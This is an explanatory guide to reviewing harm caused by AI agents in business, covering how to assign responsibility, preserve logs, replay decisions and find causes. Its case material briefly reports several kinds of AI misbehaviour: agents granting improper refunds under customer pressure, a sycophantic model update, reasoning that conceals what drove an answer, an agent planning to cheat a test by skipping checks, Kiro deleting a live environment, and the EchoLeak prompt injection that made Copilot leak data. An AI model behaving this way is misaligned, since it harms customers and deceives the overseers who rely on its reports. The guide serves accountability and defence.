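# "The AI handled it": reviewing automated business errors and deciding who answers for them

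## What a review must settle when software made the decision

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with tools such as payment, email or contract systems. An agent can send a customer a reply, pay the refund and close the file before anyone looks, whereas a chatbot that only drafts the reply leaves a person to send it. Businesses have adopted agents quickly but unevenly. In a 2025 PwC survey of 300 senior executives, reported in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, 79% said their companies were adopting agents, but only 17% said they had adopted them fully across almost all workflows and functions.

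The deployer is the company that uses an AI system in its own business, and the supplier is the company that sells the AI model or a product built on it. When an automated decision causes loss or harm, or breaks a rule, the deployer has an incident. The organised inquiry that follows is a post-incident review, which should establish what happened and why, who answers for it and what must change. Deciding who answers for it is often the hardest part, because "responsible" has several meanings, and two managers who name different people may both be right.

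### Five questions inside "who is responsible?"

In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain who loses his ship to distinguish four senses of responsibility: role, causal, liability and capacity. As the encyclopedia article *Responsibility* retells it, the captain holds the winter storms responsible for the loss, while the courts find him criminally responsible for negligence and, in separate proceedings, legally responsible for the lost lives and property. He is also morally responsible for the deaths.

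Later writers fitted the scheme to AI. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) distinguishes role, causal, legal and moral responsibility, and *What's my role?* (2024) divides moral responsibility into being answerable to others for an outcome and having voluntarily contributed to it. These distinctions give a business review five questions: who caused the error, whose job the task was, who must explain the error, who deserves blame and who must pay. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, summarised in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), also has five, but one concerns how trustworthy a person or organisation is, which a single incident rarely settles.

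The answers can involve several people, as in this invented example. An online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds. A customer named Novak sends back a lamp, and the agent pays the money to a different customer named Novak. A week earlier, a technician had changed the agent's settings so that it matched returns by surname instead of order number. The operations director had told him to make the change to clear a backlog, and to skip the usual test. Nobody told the tester. The returns manager, who was on leave, is the process owner, meaning the named person who may change or stop an automated process and who answers for its results.

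The agent sent the payment, and the technician's change led it to the wrong account. An act usually counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. By this test, the director's order was also a cause. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who applies the test to organisations, warns in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that it finds only one factor among many and does not show which factor mattered most or who is to blame.

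It was the tester's job to prevent the error, since she was supposed to test every change before it went live. But her colleagues gave her no chance to do so.

The returns manager must explain what happened to the customer and to her own superiors, although she was away and touched nothing. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes its definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to the forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and sometimes impose sanctions. An actor may owe the explanation because of its position in a hierarchy or because it is able to give one. Calling someone accountable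 therefore means little unless it is clear for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

The operations director is mainly to blame. Causing an outcome is not enough for blame, since a young child can do that without meeting the requirements for moral responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes. The encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: a causal link to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and the freedom to act otherwise. The director meets all three. The tester could not have known the possible consequences. The technician is somewhere in between, because he followed an order but could have objected. He might argue that someone else would have made the change if he had refused. Thompson rejects that excuse because every colleague could offer it, leaving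 nobody to answer for the change.

The shop still owes the first Novak the price of the lamp, whatever it recovers from the second. Liability, the legal duty to compensate or face a penalty, can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. *What's my role?* notes that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the cause.

### What "the AI handled it" leaves open

"The AI handled it" answers only the first of the five questions, and badly. The agent did send the money, but the sentence leaves out the changed setting and the director who wanted the change.

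The shop had given the agent the job of paying refunds, but that does not settle the second question, because the people who delegated the job kept the duty to see that it was safe to delegate. Luciana Rousseau of the recruitment company Morson Group described agents to ITPro as "delegated computational actors", and the article rightly adds that such systems can occupy a role without owning its consequences.

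The remaining questions need someone who can answer to a superior, be sanctioned or pay money. An agent can give a fluent account of its reasons when asked, but it has no job or assets to lose, and a reprimand would mean nothing to it. Its activity log, the time-stamped record of what it received, produced and did, is more useful to reviewers than that account, but a person still has to read the log and give the explanation. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* takes the general position that an AI system cannot be morally or legally responsible for anything.

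The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this danger in a 1996 essay, which she later revisited with Cooper and colleagues. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is part of the cause, but it has no intentions. She called this habit the computer as scapegoat, and worried that once people have one explanation for an error, "the further role and responsibility of human agents tend to be underestimated". In the constructed refund example, the file would be closed while the software agent still matched customers by surname.

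People who make this point today often quote an IBM training page from 1979, which says that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a February 2017 Twitter post by a user who said it came from internal IBM training. According to Willison, someone had found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood in 2019 destroyed the original. IBM's corporate archivist searched the collection several times without finding it, but this proves little, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, on IBM's own website, attributes the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". The page may well be genuine, but nothing public shows that it was ever company policy, so the line is best treated as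 a slogan.

Its premise, that computers cannot be accountable, is stronger than its conclusion. The philosophers above agree with the premise, but businesses have stopped following the rule drawn from it. The law firm Baker Botts reads the recent legal trend as reversing that rule, so that those who deploy a computer must answer for it because the computer cannot. The firm cites a California law that since January 2026 has barred defendants from pleading that an AI caused harm autonomously, and Air Canada's failed attempt to treat its chatbot as a separate legal entity.

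### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

A more serious defence of "the AI handled it" is that no human can fairly answer for some machines. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, meaning that a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator answers for the results; otherwise, the manufacturer does. This arrangement fails for a learning machine, which changes its own rules while it works, so no manual can describe in advance what it will do.

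Matthias's example is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The operator did not decide this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, since the lift had adjusted its own program after installation. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

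Scholars have since divided the responsibility gap into four, according to *AUDITA* (2026): gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. *AUDITA* proposes a way to trace the causes of harm among several interacting AI systems. It aims to address the culpability and public accountability gaps by producing the records needed to establish either kind of responsibility. If that approach works, part of the apparent responsibility gap is due to missing evidence.

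The difficulty of assigning responsibility predates machine learning. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Nissenbaum's 1996 essay applied the problem to software, and Cooper and colleagues set out the four levels at which she found it. A company develops software without any one person responsible for all the decisions. Separate groups write separate modules, some of them borrowed from outside. Programs depend on other programs. Hardware can fail in ways that are difficult to tell apart from faults in the code. Machine learning adds more contributors, because a deployer may build on a general-purpose model that another company trained for no particular use.

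In the classic case, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up on accident reports among the causes. It also reports that the investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any single person. The difficulty of deciding who should answer came from how people had built, sold and supervised the machine, which did not use machine learning.

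Cooper and colleagues argue that the barriers to accountability come from how companies produce software and how institutions use it, and are not necessarily inherent in software itself. This is the main reply to Matthias, and it is convincing for business incidents. Thompson says reviewers should therefore ask who designed the flawed process, or failed to redesign it, when the harm was foreseeable. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, as long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. At the hypothetical shop, anyone could have predicted that matching by surname would eventually pay the wrong person, even though nobody could have predicted which Novak would get the money.

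Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of the dangers. His argument also counts human supervision as impossible when it is ruled out for economic reasons. With a space probe or a reactor, a lack of time or information may actually make supervision impossible. With a refund, "economic reasons" means that somebody judged that checking would cost more than the errors, and that person can answer for the judgment.

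Thompson acknowledges that his reply has limits, because the problem of many hands applies to designers too. Some have left, some knew of the defect but lacked the power to fix it, and others had the power but did not know. His remedy is to appoint overseers in advance, with the authority and knowledge to change the process, so that next time it is clear whom to ask. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware puts a similar rule to ITPro: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." But *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a paper by governance practitioners, reports that regulators place responsibility on the deployer, while deployers find it difficult to keep human oversight over every agent and every decision. If the named owner cannot watch or stop the agent, the appointment only determines in advance who will be blamed.

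Some inquiries deliberately leave the question of blame open. A blameless review looks for causes in the system of work and does not punish people for honest mistakes, which can make staff more willing to speak. Thompson argues that the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 went further and declined to judge individuals at all. The commission said that its aim was not to assign individual blame, and one of its co-chairs later admitted that naming people would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson complains that such a report gives poor guidance to the next person who has to decide. A business review can avoid punishing the technician and still record that the director ordered the test skipped.

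### Three kinds of error

The five questions vary in difficulty from one incident to another. A wrong refund is an act, a payment with a time and an amount, so reviewers can work back from it to the setting that produced it and to the person who allowed the agent to make payments. This kind of error tests whether the company can trace what its software did to a person who authorized it.

A contract that renews because nobody read the notice is a different case, since nobody decided anything. An AI agent may have filed the supplier's reminder correctly, leaving no fault in the log. Thompson's causal test covers omissions as well as acts, but thousands of people failed to cancel that contract, and only someone whose job was to cancel or renew it can be at fault. The review must therefore establish whether anyone had that job.

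In the last kind of case, the company approves a vendor that its compliance staff should have stopped. The company did have a control, a check meant to prevent or catch an error, such as a spending limit, a screening rule or a second signature, but it raised no alarm. An approver, a person who must accept an automated proposal before it takes effect, may have taken the lack of an alarm to mean that the vendor was clean. Reviewers then have to find out why the control failed and whether any approver could have known that it had.

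## Securing the evidence and rebuilding what happened

Reviewers cannot answer any of the five questions until they know what the software did, and the evidence starts to disappear soon after an incident. Suppliers delete stored logs on a schedule, and engineers hurrying to correct the agent's instructions overwrite the faulty version. The company should therefore take these steps in order: stop or limit the process, preserve the logs, freeze the versions of everything the agent used, list everyone affected, and build a timeline from system records before it interviews anyone.

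### The order of work

Stopping the process seldom requires switching the agent off. An agent that can still read messages but can no longer pay money does little further damage, and the process owner can often set a narrower limit, such as sending one type of refund to an approver. Whoever applies the limit should remove the permission and change nothing else, because rewriting the agent's instructions on the first morning may fix the fault but destroys the version reviewers most need to see.

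Logs come next because they expire. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic stored the inputs and outputs of its models for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the supplier normally stores nothing. A deployer with such an agreement has only its own logs. For other deployers, the supplier may have deleted its copy before an error shows up in the quarterly accounts. The deployer should ask the supplier in writing, on the first day, to suspend deletion, and should move its own logs somewhere they won't be automatically deleted.

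The company needs to copy more than the conversation between the agent and the customer. An agent consists of a model and the code around it, known as scaffolding, which assembles the model's instructions, passes its requests to tools and filters the results. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of each component, so that investigators can see where an error entered. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an attacker to extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public notices describe what happened, but to work out how and why the assistant complied, an outsider would also need the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the record of changes to Copilot's defences.

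Freezing the versions means recording exactly which model ran, with which instructions, tools and settings, including the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Small changes to any of these can alter an agent's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and made it excessively flattering. The company suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem. A month later, somebody changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and it began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A company that records only that "the chatbot" made a mistake may end up investigating a different version from the one that made it.

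The company should keep two copies of each policy document, the text it published and the text the agent received. These should be identical, and if they differ, the difference may decide the outcome of the review.

Reviewers should identify the people affected by searching for the condition that produced the error, not for complaints, because customers who receive too little money usually write in but those who receive too much have no reason to. The search should extend beyond the dates when somebody noticed the trouble, from the last change before it to the moment the limit took effect.

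Interviews come last because reviewers can ask better questions once a timeline shows them which hours need explaining. "Why did the new text go live on Friday without a message to the support team?" will get a more useful answer than "What went wrong?" Colleagues who have discussed an incident also tend to remember it in terms of whatever explanation is circulating in the office. Interviews still matter because no system records a remark in a corridor or a manager's reason for hurrying.

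### A constructed case: 412 refunds in a weekend

In this constructed example, a retailer lets an AI agent answer return requests and pay refunds. Late on Friday, the retailer shortens its return period from 60 days to 30. The new rule covers every request that arrives after the change, including requests for goods already sold. Over the weekend the agent, which is still receiving the old policy text, issues 412 refunds. Of these, 137 are for goods bought more than 30 days earlier. Those 137 refunds average $84 and total $11,508.

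The rule about goods already sold affects which refunds were wrong. If the retailer had kept its 60-day promise to everyone who bought before Friday, it might have owed many of the 137 refunds. Reviewers need to read the policy, including its starting date and any transitional terms, before calling anything an error.

On Monday morning a finance clerk notices the unusual total. The process owner keeps the agent running because 275 of the 412 refunds were inside the new window, but she sends every request for goods older than 30 days to a member of staff. The reviewers then copy the logs and versions and assemble a timeline.

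| Time (constructed) | Source of the record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 17:00 | Website publishing system | The 30-day text replaces the 60-day text on the public returns page |
| Friday, 17:00 onwards | Store of documents supplied to the agent | No change; the agent's copy still has 60 days |
| Saturday, 07:12 | Payment processor | First refund for goods older than 30 days |
| Sunday, 22:48 | Payment processor | Last of the 137 refunds |
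| Monday, 09:30 | Finance clerk's email | First report of a problem |
| Monday, 10:05 | Permission settings | Requests beyond 30 days go to staff |

The entries come from systems that may keep time differently. If the payment processor uses UTC and the publishing system uses local time, a refund may seem to come before a policy change that it followed. Reviewers should convert all times to one time zone before working out the order of events.

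The reviewers still have to find the customers whom the agent told over the weekend that they had 60 days but who have not yet sent anything back. A list of payments leaves these customers out, but they now hold a written promise from the retailer. The reviewers also have to check the 275 refunds inside the window, since the amounts may be wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

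At this stage somebody may already have written that the agent broke the refund policy 137 times, even though the agent never received the text it is being judged against. Professional testers have made the same mistake. Kirgis and colleagues examined an airline customer-service test from the company Sierra, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and has to follow a policy document. They picked out tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse, then read the logs and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine of these, the answer the testers had marked as correct conflicted with the policy they had given the agent. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

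### Replaying the decisions

The timeline shows that the agent had the old text when it paid, but the agent might have approved the same requests under any policy. Reviewers can test whether the old text caused the payments by giving the same agent the recorded cases again, changing one thing and comparing the decisions.

In the constructed case, the reviewers set up a copy of the agent with the model version, settings and instructions they froze on Monday. They give it a dummy payment tool, so nobody receives money, and a copy of the order records from the weekend. They run each of the 137 cases five times with the 60-day text and five times with the 30-day text, for 1,370 decisions in total. They also run the 275 refunds inside the window with the new text to check that the agent doesn't refuse everything. If it did, its refusals of the 137 cases would not be evidence about the policy.

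With the old text, the copy approves all 137 late requests in every run, so the replay has reproduced the weekend. If it had refused many of them, the copy would be missing something that influenced the original decisions. With the new text, the copy pays the 275 valid refunds, refuses 131 of the late requests in every run and still approves six. By the usual test, the old text was therefore a cause of 131 of the late payments, because the agent would not have made them without it.

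The six need another explanation, and the reviewers have to read their logs one by one. The order system may have held a wrong purchase date, or a customer may have persuaded the agent to break policy. Kirgis and colleagues measured the second kind of failure on 13 tasks from the airline test in which the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. They counted how often each model granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on the ordinary test, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. If the retailer's reviewers had stopped at the stale document, they would have corrected the text and left any such weakness in place.

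Each case needs several runs because the same agent can decide it differently from one run to the next. The airline test measures this as the probability that an agent will complete a task correctly five times out of five. Across 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, that probability averaged 20.8% on the original tasks and 40.0% after Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty ones. Newer models are probably more consistent, but a review depends on how consistent the model that made the decision was.

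Five runs per case are enough to judge the batch but too few to judge a single case. Suppose an agent with the new text approves a particular late request one time in ten. The chance that it refuses five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so five refusals are quite compatible with an occasional approval. Over 30 runs, the chance that it refuses every time falls to about 4%. The 131 cases together make 655 runs without one approval. If the cases are similar and the runs independent, a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of runs) puts the true approval rate below about half a percent. If one customer's refund is disputed, the reviewers should run that case many more times.

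Conversations are the hardest cases to replay. The recorded customer was answering what the agent said at the time, so if the agent says something different under the new text, the customer's next message no longer fits. Reviewers can avoid this by replaying only the final decision, with everything the agent had seen up to that point. But in some of those conversations the agent will already have told the customer that the limit was 60 days, so the old policy is still in the transcript and can affect the decision. Reviewers can also restart the conversation with a simulated customer, but then they have to check the simulated customer's behaviour too. A careful review does both and looks at the cases where the results differ.

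It can also be hard to establish what the agent saw. Kirgis and colleagues point out that instructions may come from the task, the scaffolding and the model's supplier at once. A deployer may not have the supplier's instructions, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model before anyone tries to rerun it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies give investigators of serious incidents secure access to the same model version and surrounding software. Most refund disputes won't justify that access, and reviewers should then say that their reconstruction is approximate and name the parts they guessed.

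### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

On Monday morning somebody will probably ask the agent why it paid, and it will give a clear, polite answer, perhaps that it "misinterpreted the return window". Reviewers should not record this answer as a finding. Unless the company has given the agent stored memory, the question starts a new run that retains nothing from the weekend, possibly on a different version of the model. If the person asking pastes in the transcript, the model will interpret a log that the reviewers could have read for themselves. Without the transcript, it can only produce a plausible guess.

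A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match what it did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the one. It learned to explain addition from text written by people, which is full of explanations of that kind.

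Many current agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and the log may contain it. This reasoning is better evidence than an explanation the agent gives afterwards, because it comes from the run in question, but it may still leave out what drove the decision. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions from 13 kinds of reasoning task, with prompts that hinted at a particular answer. In some prompts the correct answer to every worked example was "A", and in others the user mentioned which answer he favoured. When the hint pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such answers, and only one mentioned the hint.

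Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, an honest account of the reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

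Suppliers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages do not apply to an agent in use at the end of 2026, but the method still does. Researchers could not tell from the explanations whether a hint had mattered, so they removed it and ran the question again. The retailer's replay used the same method.

Recorded reasoning is still worth reading, especially when it contains something damaging. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning revealed its plan to cheat on a test by skipping the checks of its code. They also report a warning from the same research that a model penalised for reasoning about cheating could learn to hide the behaviour. In the refund case, a line such as "the customer is on day 45 of 60" is good evidence that the agent was using the old text. But if the reasoning in one of the six remaining cases does not mention the customer's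 pleading, the pleading may still have affected the outcome, so the reviewers should remove it and run the case again.

### Post Office Horizon

A company that has learned to distrust the agent's story can still make the mistake of trusting its system records completely, as the British Post Office did, with disastrous results. Unlike people who say "the AI handled it", the Post Office blamed the people around the software instead of the software. In 1999 it introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, and went on to use it in thousands of branches. Sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run those branches, began to find shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and over 15 years it prosecuted 736 of them on evidence from Horizon, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office inquiry must examine rule on IT evidence*.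 Many went to prison or became bankrupt.

One of them was Seema Misra. The barrister Paul Marshall, a severe critic of the judges involved, describes her trial in an opinion article, *Naivety of computer evidence leaves door ajar for more miscarriages of justice*. The prosecution taunted her for failing to identify any particular problem with her Horizon terminal. She could only point to the effect, that her accounts did not balance, and the jury convicted her of theft. Marshall writes that the cause was almost certainly a software bug, and that it took ten years to establish this.

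A group of sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates proved in the High Court in 2019 that errors in Horizon could produce such shortfalls. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* puts the number of wrongful convictions at more than 700. The Court of Appeal and other courts overturned some individually, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

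The public inquiry into the affair, under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the affair. Solicitors Journal reports that evidence to the inquiry showed the Post Office knew of bugs that sub-postmasters could not see, and that it did not disclose them to the people it was prosecuting.

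An agent's activity log is also a computer record, and reviewers should check it against a record from another system. At the constructed retailer, the agent's log lists 412 refunds, and the payment processor's list should contain the same 412, with the same amounts. Any difference would itself be a finding. Reviewers should be particularly careful if the log seems to incriminate an employee, such as a clerk who appears to have approved a late refund. The clerk should see the log and be able to propose other explanations for the reviewers to test. Misra had no such opportunity, because the organisation that accused her controlled the records that might have cleared her.

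The law had made the Post Office's task easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer-produced statement out of evidence unless somebody showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the other side must prove that it worked. The Ministry of Justice summarises the position in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

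Marshall thinks the presumption rests on the false beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office argued for the change when the Law Commission consulted on it.

Governments of both main parties have hesitated to reverse the change. In 2024 a minister argued that a different burden of proof could obstruct prosecutors, because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent (quoted in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, replied that evidence so pervasive could hardly remain above the law. In January 2025 the next government consulted on reform. It proposed to cover records that software generates, including AI and accounting programs like Horizon, but not what a device merely captures,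 such as text messages and photographs. An AI agent's activity log would contain both kinds of record, since it holds the customer's own words and the software's decisions.

On 10 March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish the presumption, and Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces the text. Courts could still have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answers the objection that prosecutors would have to prove every computer sound, because they would have needed proof only after a reasonable challenge. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter from the minister about other countries. According to the letter, a party relying on digital evidence in France must show that it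 is reliable and unaltered, and systems in Germany must meet formal test protocols. He remarked that criminal justice there had "not ground to a halt".

The minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, and the sponsor withdrew the amendment. Arbuthnot was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but he said that changing the rules "leaves in place the absurdity" of presuming computer evidence reliable. According to Westminster Brief, another speaker in the debate complained that the government's call for evidence had closed almost a year before. Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer error could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

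The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer had worked correctly, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). It approved draft changes, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the part of the rules on hearsay, where the draft changes would have gone. The presumption therefore remains in place, despite the scandal that discredited it. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal by a sub-postmaster convicted on evidence from Capture, the faulty system that branches used before Horizon. He said she had died and her elderly husband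 was waiting for the result.

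## Finding the cause of the error

A timeline and a replay can identify the change that produced an error without explaining why it happened. In the constructed refund case, the replay traced 131 late payments to the old policy text, but it could not show why the website received the new text and the agent did not. Reviewers are often under pressure to stop before they find the reason. By then they can name the agent that acted or the employee nearest to it, and that seems to explain the error.

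### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell and colleagues took their method from accident investigation. Aviation investigators use a classification that starts with the unsafe act, such as a pilot's slip, and then covers the pilot's working conditions, the supervision, and the organisation. An investigator who has to fill in all four levels cannot easily stop at the pilot's mistake. Ezell and colleagues likewise treat an AI agent's error as the end of a chain of causes, which they sort into three categories.

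System factors are design choices that stay the same across uses of the agent: the data and feedback that shaped the model, the training method, the scaffolding, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives every time). A fault in any of these can cause a whole class of incidents. The supplier normally does the training, while a deployer that builds its own agent often writes the system prompt and some of the scaffolding.

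Contextual factors are specific to the task: how somebody defined it, which tools the agent had and what information it received. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. When the order system rejects the request because the agent has sent too many, the agent gives generic advice instead, even though the model hasn't changed.

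Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent uses what it has, and they can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to add payments to its website through Stripe, a payment company. The agent might overlook code that already does part of the job and plan a duplicate (observation), or fail to grasp that a subscription means charging the customer every month (understanding). It might build its own form for card numbers when Stripe supplies a safer one (decision-making), or write otherwise correct code but leave out the handling of failed payments (execution). Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe faults that anyone can observe in the output, without implying that the agent has a human kind of mind.

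Reviewers find cognitive errors first because they are closest to the harm. But Ezell and colleagues hold that system and contextual factors cause these errors, so a reviewer who finds that the agent misunderstood something has reason to keep looking for what caused the misunderstanding.

For each category, reviewers need a record that could rule it out. They can check the contextual factors against the user's request and the documents the agent retrieved, and the system factors against the system prompt, the scaffolding logs and the record of changes. The agent's actions and written reasoning are relevant to all three categories, though the reasoning may leave out what drove the decision. The table applies this to some everyday failures, and its last column adds the kind of rerun the retailer's reviewers used.

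| Failure | Category | Record to look at | Rerun that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent relied on a stale document | Contextual (information) | The text the agent received, with its date | Supply the current text |
| An instruction had two reasonable meanings | Contextual (task definition), or system if the wording is in the system prompt | The exact wording of the request and the system prompt | Reword the instruction |
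| The agent could do more than its job required | Contextual (tools) | Permission settings at the time, and every tool the agent called | Remove the extra permission |
| The agent misread a clear request | Cognitive (understanding) | The request, the written reasoning and the action | Repeat the request many times, then phrase it differently |
| A lookup failed and the agent carried on | Contextual (tools), then cognitive (execution) | Error messages from the tool | Repeat the case with the lookup working |

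The categories overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever one points to a useful correction. For example, when hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into sending private data to a stranger, it is worth both improving the filter on what the agent reads, which is the engineers' job, and blocking such pages, which is the deployer's.

Even a good classification of an error may not identify its cause. In EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant may have failed to distinguish an attacker's hidden command from a user's request, or it may have identified the command as foreign and followed it anyway. The public record fits both explanations. Separating email text from instructions more clearly would help in the first case but might not in the second.

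The framework also lacks the aviation classification's level for the organisation. Its three categories describe the agent and its surroundings, so an unrealistic deadline or a team too small to maintain its documents has no obvious place in them. Reviewers at a deployer should add an organisational level, since documents usually go stale because of how the work was organised.

### The dispute over Amazon's outages

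Amazon's troubles between December 2025 and March 2026 show how much informed people can disagree about what caused an event. Amazon is both a supplier and a deployer of AI coding tools. The Financial Times broke the story, and other outlets added documents and replies from the company.

The December case concerned Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system without human intervention. Kiro deleted the environment in which the system ran and rebuilt it. A service that customers use to examine their cloud costs was interrupted for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter gave this account, and three employees said that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had played a part in an earlier outage.

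Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, no customer had enquired about it, and the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It called the report of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. A spokesperson quoted by Jacobs called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and said the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

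A person with those permissions could also have deleted the environment by hand, but that shows only that the permissions made the damage possible. Whether the agent contributed depends on whether it was more likely to choose deletion than an engineer doing the same job. Amazon could estimate how often Kiro chooses deletion by giving it the same task many times in a copy of the system. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

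AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which The Decoder finds hard to reconcile with "user error". The objection is only partly right, because peer review is also the usual remedy for human mistakes. Still, by adding the check, Amazon treated its absence as something worth correcting, and the engineer who made the mistake had presumably not designed the approval process.

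The problems reached Amazon's shopping website in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times's count of four high-severity incidents in a week. In one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* (Canadian Occupational Safety) lists reported losses of 120,000 orders from an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million from another on 5 March.

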